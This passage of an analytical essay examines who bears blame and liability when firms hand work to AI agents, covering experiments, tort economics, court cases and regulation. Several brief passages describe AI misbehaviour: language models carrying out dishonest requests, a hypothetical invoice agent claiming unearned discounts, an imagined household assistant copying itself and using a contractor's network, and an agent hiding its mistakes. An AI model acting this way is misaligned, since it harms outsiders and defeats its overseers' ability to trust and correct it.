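When another review was free, nearly all managers asked for one, including 98% of those in the AI tool group. The researchers therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Since managers caught only about 40% on average, requesting a review was usually the right choice. In firms with AI agents on the organization chart, the AI employee label made managers more likely to choose correctly, and its effect was about 20 percentage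 points higher than in other firms. Some of these managers probably knew they had not checked the work carefully.

The firm might then lose no accuracy. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same rate as managers in these firms who believed a tool had drafted the documents. With the AI tool label, managers catch 37% of the errors and send half of the work on for a second review, so 49% are caught in total. With the AI employee label, managers catch 30% and send on 72% of the work, and the total is again 49%. The firm catches as many errors with the employee label but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 documents.

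That calculation assumes that there is a second reviewer and that she is more careful than the first. If she also sees the work as an AI employee's and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 45%. If nobody is free to review the work, it falls to 30%. A firm that has cut a management layer is more likely to have nobody free, and its finance director receives requests from managers who each think the problem is someone else's.

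Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who is held responsible for what it does wrong. In Holmström's terms, this gives the owner back the share of the blame that had gone to the AI. It would give her more reason to check the agent's work but no more time to do so, and without that time she may be little more than a scapegoat.

### Delegating to escape blame

Managers may also shift responsibility deliberately by choosing who makes a decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose, who had the same interest in the unequal split. In some versions, the two players who had no say in the split could then pay to take points away from the others.

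When the first player chose the unequal split himself, he took most of the punishment. When he delegated and the second player chose the same split, the punishment fell mainly on the second player, although the first could easily have guessed what would happen. People also delegated much more often when the others could punish them, so one reason they delegated was to avoid blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher could predict punishment well from how much each person's choice had raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose the payables firm's clerks wrongly reject 4% of valid invoices and an AI agent would reject 5%. By choosing the agent, a manager raises the chance that a valid invoice is rejected by one percentage point. The agent's decision to reject the invoice raises that chance from 5% to 100%. By this measure nearly all the blame belongs to the agent, which nobody can punish, whereas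 the second player in the experiment lost points.

A supplier might not reason like this about software. The experiment involved only people, and suppliers know that somebody chose to install the agent. Still, the finding helps explain why a manager might prefer the agent to make an unpopular decision even if she could make a better one herself.

People may also behave less honestly when they delegate to AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies, most of them based on a game in which participants report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, at most about 16% asked for honest reports.

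The dial allowed people to get false reports without asking for them. The effect appeared whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so it wasn't only due to dishonest people preferring machines. Further studies compared human helpers with large language models that received written instructions. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than the humans, but the machines were much more likely to carry out openly dishonest requests. The models tested are now old, and explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating, though usually not to zero.

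The participants were anonymous, played for small sums and did not have to explain their choices to a boss, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a company. But firms often instruct AI agents by setting goals. Suppose the payables manager tells the invoice agent to maximise discounts for early payment, and it starts claiming them on invoices the firm paid late. When a supplier complains, the finance director will find no instruction from the manager that told the agent to do that.

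## Who pays when a firm's AI decision harms an outsider?

If an invoice agent wrongly claims a discount, the firm still owes the supplier the full price under the contract. A court would normally order it to pay even if everyone there had been careful, so the supplier does not need to find out who was to blame. Other outsiders have no contract with the firm, or have lost something their contract doesn't cover, such as their health or a fair chance of a job. They often have to show that somebody was at fault, which is harder when software did most of the work.

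### What a review is worth

Economists judge liability rules largely by whether they lead people to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose an AI agent sets the temperature for each consignment in a firm's cold stores, and a wrong setting spoils $100,000 of someone else's food. The agent gets 2% of settings wrong. Having a person review each setting costs $500 a consignment and cuts the error rate to 0.5%. The review therefore reduces the expected harm from $2,000 to $500 a consignment, preventing $1,500 of harm for $500.

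Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. By a test American judges sometimes use, reasonable care includes reviewing an AI decision if the review costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

| Firm's expected cost for each consignment | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
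| Strict liability, firm bears the full loss | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Negligence, firm bears the full loss | $500 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability, firm bears a quarter of the loss | $625 | $500 |

A firm that bears the full loss reviews the AI's decisions under either rule. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the 0.5% of errors that remain, while under negligence the owner of the food pays for them.

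The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the liability rule also affects how much of a risky activity a firm takes on. Suppose one more consignment would earn the firm $800, or $300 after paying for the review, and would still be expected to cause $500 of harm. Under strict liability the firm turns the consignment down, but under negligence it accepts, because somebody else bears that harm. Similarly, a firm that reviews its AI's decisions with reasonable care has little reason under negligence to limit how many decisions it hands over.

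Negligence is also harder for a court to apply, because the court has to know what a review costs and how many errors it prevents. With a new AI system, perhaps nobody knows. Strict liability avoids those questions, but it gives the owner of the food less reason to label it correctly, unless the court reduces compensation for careless victims.

### Firms that expect to pay for only part of the harm

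If the firm expects to bear only a quarter of the loss, the review saves it $375 and costs $500, so it doesn't review. In this example, the review is worth its cost only if the firm expects to bear at least a third of the loss.

A small firm with only $25,000 can pay at most a quarter of a $100,000 loss. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A large firm might also expect to pay a quarter of the losses it causes, if only one victim in four discovers the error, sues and wins. Courts could correct for that by making the large firm pay four times the loss whenever a victim wins, but higher damages wouldn't get any more money from the small firm.

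A negligence rule makes the problem less severe, because a firm that reviews the decision is not liable. The review then saves the firm a quarter of $2,000, or $500, exactly what it costs. But this advantage disappears if the court makes a firm that skipped the review pay only for errors the review would have prevented. A review would prevent three quarters of the errors, so the saving falls back to $375.

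### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

Most employees are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a clerk who sets the temperatures for stored food has $10,000 in savings. If the food's owners could sue only him, taking $500 worth of care would reduce the damages he pays by just $150 on average. His employer can pay much more, and can also train, supervise and dismiss him.

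Lewis Kornhauser in 1982 and Alan Sykes in 1984 built economic accounts of vicarious liability on reasoning like this. If an employee could pay for any harm he caused, and he and the firm could agree on exactly how careful he should be, it would matter little which of them the law held liable, because his wages would adjust. The choice matters a good deal when he can't pay. The benefit of holding the firm liable also depends on how much it can influence his care.

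This argument applies at least as strongly to AI agents. An AI agent has no savings, and only the firm and its suppliers can make it more reliable. The legal rule is harder to extend than the economic argument, because an employer is normally vicariously liable only when an employee has done something wrong.

### When it is expensive to look for errors

Making firms pay can also discourage them from finding their own errors, because an investigation that may prevent future wrongs also produces evidence of past ones. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman showed this in a 1997 article, *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, about firms that police their employees.

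Suppose the AI agent in the cold stores has already spoiled eight consignments. Two owners will trace the cause on their own, and the firm expects to pay them $200,000. An audit would cost $20,000 and prevent four more errors next year, which would save outsiders $400,000. The firm would have paid for only one of those four errors, so the audit would save it $100,000. But the audit's records would also help the other six owners claim $600,000, so the firm would lose money by doing the audit.

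Arlen and Kraakman considered ways to change this, such as lower penalties for firms that monitor and report wrongdoing, or additional penalties for those that don't. The problem may be worse with AI, because a firm can easily record every decision and re-examine thousands of them. If a firm ran random audits to find out how often its AI is wrong, a claimant's lawyer could learn the error rate from them too.

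### No careless employee to point to

If a clerk sets the wrong temperature, the owner of the food has to prove that the clerk was careless and can then collect from the firm. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a person who can commit a legal wrong. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The owner therefore has to show that the firm, or somebody in it, was careless in using the AI agent. According to a California Legislature analysis of *AB 316*, a 2025 bill, negligence law holds developers or users of AI liable if they don't take reasonable care in overseeing or deploying it.

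Some scholars would extend employers' liability to AI anyway. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, accept the principle that whoever can best manage a risk should bear it, but they doubt that the legal tests would work for AI. An employer is liable only for what employees do within the scope of their employment. To decide this, judges ask whether the employer could foresee the lapse and whether the employee was pursuing a private purpose. Courts have treated drunkenness as within that scope for sailors but not for truck drivers. An AI agent doesn't get drunk or tired and has no private purposes, so these tests may not fit it.

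It is also hard to say what a careful AI agent would have done. A court can compare a surgeon with other competent surgeons, because licensing exams, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases have established what to expect. Cheong and colleagues point out that benchmarks for AI agents rank models, but a judge can't tell from them what level of performance is acceptable.

Flattening makes the claimant's task even harder, because fewer human decisions mean fewer chances to prove that someone was careless. Before the firm used AI, a clerk set the temperature and a supervisor approved it, and the owner could try to show that either had been careless. Now one manager approves the AI's settings, spending 36 seconds on each. A court may find that she did all a reasonable person could in that time. The owner must then prove that the firm was careless in giving her that workload or in choosing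 the AI, and most of the evidence is in the firm's files.

This could also change whether the firm pays for reviews. Suppose owners win 60% of the time when they can blame a clerk, and 25% of the time when they have to blame the way the firm organised its work. A review is worth paying for only if owners win at least a third of the time, so a firm that replaces its clerks with AI also has a financial reason to get rid of the reviewer.

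Those percentages are invented, and the effect could go the other way. An owner may find it easier to show that a firm had no reviews than to find one clerk's mistake among thousands of settings. Courts in common-law countries can also infer carelessness from the accident itself, if such accidents rarely happen without it and the firm controlled what caused the harm. This inference would suit a case where food spoils in a locked cold store, but not a rejected job application, because careful recruiters turn down good people every day.

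### Can a firm blame the software?

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to a BBC report in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The phrase "separate legal entity" seems to have been the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument implied.

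The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt didn't have to show which employee had failed, or how. But this was a small claim in a tribunal whose decisions do not bind the courts, and the error was unusually easy to prove because the correct policy was on the same website.

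California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Under AB 316, which has applied since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not claim that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law therefore covers firms that only use AI, although the bill's author, Assemblymember Krell, mainly had consumer products in mind. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her on chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm.

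AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence it bars. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that the bill would stop firms from presenting any evidence about an AI system's part in an accident, but the enacted text allows evidence on what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accepted that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

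The cold-store firm therefore can't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the AI caused the harm. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the AI would read a new kind of label, or that the supplier was at fault. The owner of the food still has to prove that the firm was careless. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

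### Workday and the employers who use it

The most important American case on suppliers is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and every one of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, meaning people or companies that act on their behalf. The question was whether a software supplier could be an agent.

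In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment-law blog, explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them". The court reasoned that otherwise employers could hand discriminatory screening to software, and its makers would escape liability. The National Law Review adds that the court would not extend this reasoning to a company selling spreadsheets, even if an employer used one to filter applicants unfairly, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

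In that ruling, the court accepted Mobley's account for the sake of argument, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against him. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can sue over practices that disproportionately affect older people. This matters for firms where software makes most decisions, because such a claim doesn't require that anybody intended to discriminate or was careless.

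In June Lin refused to dismiss two more claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). One relied on California's discrimination law, which could cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. The other alleged that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for disability. In July she denied Workday's request to appeal before the case ended (Mealey's, 2026, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*).

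In its latest filings, from 10 November 2026, Workday asks Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments. Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which AI features to switch on. Applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday argues that, for the great majority of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

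Workday is right that recruiters at each employer have formal authority over who gets a job, but Mobley's case depends on who had real authority. If a recruiter had 500 applications and opened only those the software ranked highest, the software in effect rejected the others, whereas if she opened them all, she made the decisions. Workday argues that a court could find this out only job by job, and employers may well have used the software very differently. Records of which applications recruiters opened would probably settle the matter better than either side's description of the software.

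A ruling against the group would not change who is liable, but fewer people would probably sue. An applicant who suspects that an algorithm marked him down has little evidence of his own, and a lawsuit over one lost job is rarely worth the trouble. Workday could then expect to pay for a much smaller share of any harm, like the cold-store firm that expects to pay for only a quarter.

Employers remain liable even if the supplier is liable too. Sellers notes that the federal employment regulator has held employers responsible for bias in tools they buy. There is a good economic reason to hold both liable. A supplier with millions of applications can tell whether its software is unfair to older people and can correct it for every customer. An employer with 30 applicants for one job can't tell, but only the employer decides whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

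### Software as a defective product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software producers. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it now treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A firm that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its rules cover products that go on sale or into use after that date.

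The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or its link to the harm would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that such a defect or link is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. Cheong and colleagues explain that such rules matter for AI because, without internal records, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful output came from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a restriction it had imposed to prevent something worse.

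These rules reduce the advantage of keeping poor records but do not remove it. A firm that never logged its AI's decisions has less evidence to disclose, although the court may presume a defect anyway.

The directive would help few of the outsiders described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of personal data files. A wholesaler that owned the food in the cold store could not claim. A family who fell ill from eating the food could claim against the AI's developer if a defect in the AI had caused the illness. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a supplier whose invoice an AI agent had wrongly rejected. It doesn't cover discrimination either.

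In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including those against firms that only use AI. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most claims against firms that use somebody else's AI, and it varies a lot. German employers, for example, can often avoid liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully.

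### Should agency law apply to AI agents?

A person or company is bound by agreements its human agent makes with outsiders within the agent's authority, and sometimes by agreements the agent only appeared to have authority to make. A similar rule suits AI agents that make promises. If a firm puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, customers can reasonably expect the firm to honor the answers.

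It is less clear whom an AI agent acts for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they persistently influence what an AI agent does even when it is supposed to be acting for a user. Lee thinks that agency law can't yet deal with them but that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon it. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, argues that the AI agent can't be a legal agent and that the company providing the service should be. In its hypothetical example, a literary agency uses AI to pitch novels to publishers. The agency would represent the author and take full responsibility for whatever the AI wrote.

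The literary agency's case is easy because one company sells the service under its own name. The cold-store firm might use a model from one company, hosted by another, inside software from a third. Cheong and colleagues warn that making all of them liable would penalise some that had little control over the result.

### Strict liability for the firm that uses AI

A simpler rule would make whoever uses an AI agent pay for any harm it causes, even if no one was careless. The owner of the food would not need to find a careless clerk, and the firm could not reduce what it owes by removing the people whose mistakes a claimant could prove. Cheong and colleagues favour strict liability for defined categories of harm, and rules that shift the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence.

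One objection is that firms could save money by using people who make more errors. Suppose a careful clerk gets 0.8% of temperatures wrong, the AI agent and its reviewer together get 0.5% wrong, and both options cost the same to run. If negligence applies to the clerk and strict liability to the AI, the firm pays nothing for the clerk's errors and $500 a consignment for the AI's. It will choose the clerk, although expected harm is then $300 a consignment higher. The lawyer Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that negligence should instead apply to a computer that takes over a person's work, partly to avoid discouraging safer machines. Holding firms strictly liable for both kinds of error would also remove the distortion, but would change far more of the law.

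Hadfield and Koh raise another difficulty. Legal systems rarely make people pay for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and even strict product liability has exceptions for such cases. Firms increasingly give AI agents broad goals, and it is uncertain how well they can limit what the agents do in pursuing them. But a firm chooses to set such a goal, which is a reason to hold it strictly liable. If a small firm cannot pay, strict liability on the user alone gives too little protection, which is an argument for making the supplier liable as well or requiring insurance.

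### A name on every AI agent

Moffatt knew whom to sue because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website. An outsider may not know who is behind an AI agent that sends an email or makes an offer on an online market. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring any AI agent that enters into transactions to have a registered person or organisation legally accountable for its actions.

Registration would let the outsider know where to send the claim. A court would still have to decide whether the registered party had done anything wrong, unless the law made that party strictly liable. Firms might also register the party with the least to lose, such as a subsidiary with no assets. If the law allowed a firm to name an employee, the firm could name somebody who neither chose the AI agent nor had time to check it.

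### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that it will often be hard even to identify which AI did something. They imagine an AI household assistant in 2030 that offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later FBI agents call, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and the others all say they followed instructions.

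One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Its AI managers could let other AI agents act for it within limits. Every action on its behalf would have to carry a digital certificate, so an injured outsider could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

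Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to influence how AI agents behave. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal. If these belong to the A-corp and a court can take them away, the agent has a reason to avoid causing harm. The A-corp's managers would also have a reason to share control only with AI agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

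This reasoning applies only to AI agents that pursue lasting goals and plan for the loss of resources. An invoice agent that processes one file and stops does neither. DeBardeleben warned that an AI agent trying to avoid losing its assets might hide its mistakes.

The judgment-proof problem is a more practical difficulty. A New York taxi owner allegedly divided his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs ran over a pedestrian, New York's highest court held in 1966 that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. An owner of AI agents could split a business among A-corps in the same way. If an A-corp that sets temperatures in cold stores has $25,000, it will skip the $500 review for the same reason the small firm did. It would need about $33,000 for the review to be worth paying for, and $100,000 to compensate the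 owner of one spoiled consignment.

A law could require each A-corp to hold enough money to cover the worst harm it could do, but somebody would have to estimate that harm. If the money ran out, the injured outsider would have to show that the human owners could reasonably have prevented the harm. The more completely AI agents run the company, the fewer decisions its owners make that a court could find careless.

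## Which people inside the firm can be held to account?

After an AI error, several parties can pursue people inside the firm, whether or not the firm has paid for the harm. Shareholders can sue the directors, a regulator can fine an executive, a professional body can discipline whoever signed off on the work, and a boss can blame whoever was closest to the error. These parties use different tests, so someone who had no time to check the AI's decision is treated very differently depending on who pursues them.

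### Directors and officers

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, so its Court of Chancery largely sets the standard for their boards. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways to breach it. Directors may fail to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems to them, or they may have one and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and weren't just careless. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company and not to the people it harmed.

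Two cases about Boeing show how much the reporting system matters. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders sue over two crashes of the 737 Max, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. On 13 August 2026 the same court dismissed a suit over the door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that shareholders pointed to "dozens of alleged red flags", but the court found that the board had set up robust reporting mechanisms and exercised its business judgment.

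Directors without such a system are at more risk. In September 2025 the court let most claims proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who allegedly had no system to oversee compliance with drug regulations (Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). But the first *Caremark* trial, about a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream, took place only in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, even though their testimony had raised doubts about how the company monitored red flags.

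In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that officers also have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, but an officer who sees a serious enough warning sign elsewhere must report it to someone who can deal with it. If a firm abolishes the post of chief risk officer and gives the work to the finance chief, the finance chief's duty expands to cover that work.

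No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Matera argues that AI leaves the oversight standard unchanged but affects how directors can show good faith, because software now helps determine which risks they see.

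Suppose an AI system reads 2,000 supplier complaints a month and passes the five it ranks as most serious to the board. If it leaves out one that reveals a fraud, the directors have not consciously ignored that complaint, because they never saw it. They also have a reporting system. Perhaps they should have had somebody test what the system leaves out, but failing to think of that would normally be careless rather than dishonest.

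A wider span of control makes an officer legally safer in one respect, because the more people report to her, the easier it is to believe that she missed a warning rather than chose to ignore it.

### Senior managers in British finance

Executives in the UK's financial firms face a stricter test. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility, without having to prove bad faith.

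The closest precedent to an AI failure is probably TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that the company that built the platform, part of the same banking group, was ready to run it. Nobody expected him to find the faults himself. A manager who buys an AI system could similarly have to show why she believed it would work.

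It is less clear how much assurance is enough. In January, members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to explain this by the end of the year (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2026). Critics have argued that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is too burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding.

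Sheldon Mills then led a review for the FCA, which published it in July. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes the review's five levels of autonomy. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool. At the second, the two work together. At the third, the AI recommends and the person decides. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action that the person approves. At the fifth, the AI acts within limits while the person watches the results. The payables manager is at the fourth level.

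The review found the rules broadly sound but expected that showing who is accountable would become harder as AI approaches the last two levels. It concluded that individuals remain accountable for outcomes even when they do not directly control all of a model's behaviour. It was more cautious about the FCA's own work, recommending that the regulator let its AI reach the fourth level but not the fifth.

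On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability (LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026)). David Rundle, a lawyer, complained that they shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). It is therefore fairly clear that the business and its senior managers are accountable, but much less clear what would satisfy the regulator.

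Addleshaw Goddard gives a hard example. A senior manager approves an AI tool for customers' cases after it does well in a pilot. She knows it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and adds safeguards. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers see strong arguments that she is not personally culpable for approving it, though they accept the point is arguable.

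Her approval may be easier to defend than what she did afterwards. If 5% of cases go badly wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone able to recognise a bad result could have found the problem within days by checking such a sample. If the tool kept harming customers for a year, the regulator could reasonably ask why nobody had looked at 60 files.

PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime never required senior managers to do everything themselves, so a wide span of control is not a breach. But under the FCA's guidance on penalties, a senior manager should delegate work to someone with the necessary capacity and competence, and then oversee it effectively. If the payables manager worked in a bank, her finance director would find it hard to argue that she had the capacity to check invoices in 36 seconds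 each. Overload, which gives an officer an excuse in Delaware, may therefore be evidence in British finance against whoever caused it.

### Lawyers, auditors and engineers

Some professionals answer for work because they signed it. A lawyer's signature on most documents filed in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. An invented citation takes a few minutes to catch, so lawyers who file one have little excuse.

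In an Alabama prison case, a lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to filings without checking them, and the cited cases did not exist. In July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. One was the head of the practice group, who had not added the citations but whose name was on the filings. The judge did not sanction their law firm because she found it had taken reasonable precautions.

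Fines tend to be small. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with invented quotations. Losing a client or a reputation probably costs more than the fine.

In June 2025 the High Court in London also considered the duties of senior lawyers. A solicitor had filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist, relying on research that his client had done with AI. The court referred him to his regulator and told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures against such errors. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. A partner who supervises twice as many juniors can still meet that duty if somebody checks the citations.

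An audit partner in the US is responsible for the whole audit but can delegate much of the supervision. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, punished the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner over work that clients used in more than 1,500 filings. The firm had recorded reviews and planning meetings that never took place. The owner paid $2 million and can no longer practise as an accountant before the SEC.

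AI was not the problem there, but it could make inadequate review harder to spot because it can produce convincing files for work that nobody supervised. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without that information, a partner who signs an audit has little basis for trusting the tools used in it.

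Engineers have the oldest version of the rule. In most American states, a licensed engineer may put his seal only on work that he has done or closely directed. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed, killing 114 people. A change to the steel rods supporting them had doubled the load on a critical connection, and nobody at the engineering firm had calculated whether the connection could bear it. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and his boss, whose seal was on the structural drawings. The boss had left the details to the project engineer, but under Missouri law his seal made him responsible for them.

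This is the only rule so far that limits how much one person can sign. If AI lets an engineer's team produce ten times as many drawings, he cannot closely direct ten times as much work. To comply, he has to leave most of the drawings for other engineers to seal.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires firms that use AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring and access to essential services, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires developers to build these "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

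These rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

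The Act does not limit how many decisions one overseer may handle. An employer could train a recruiter, give her the authority to reject the software's rankings and then send her 500 applications a day. A court might read "necessary support" to include enough time, but none has yet ruled on this. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

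The firm faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks these rules. The Act imposes no fine on the overseer for missing an error, though her employer can still blame her.

Older European data-protection rules already limit what a human signature can achieve. They restrict decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked for real authority, not just the lender's formal authority.

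### The person nearest the machine

Some people below the senior managers and professionals watch an AI system or approve its output, often with no power to change how it works. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that these people tend to take the blame for the system's failures. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

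In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

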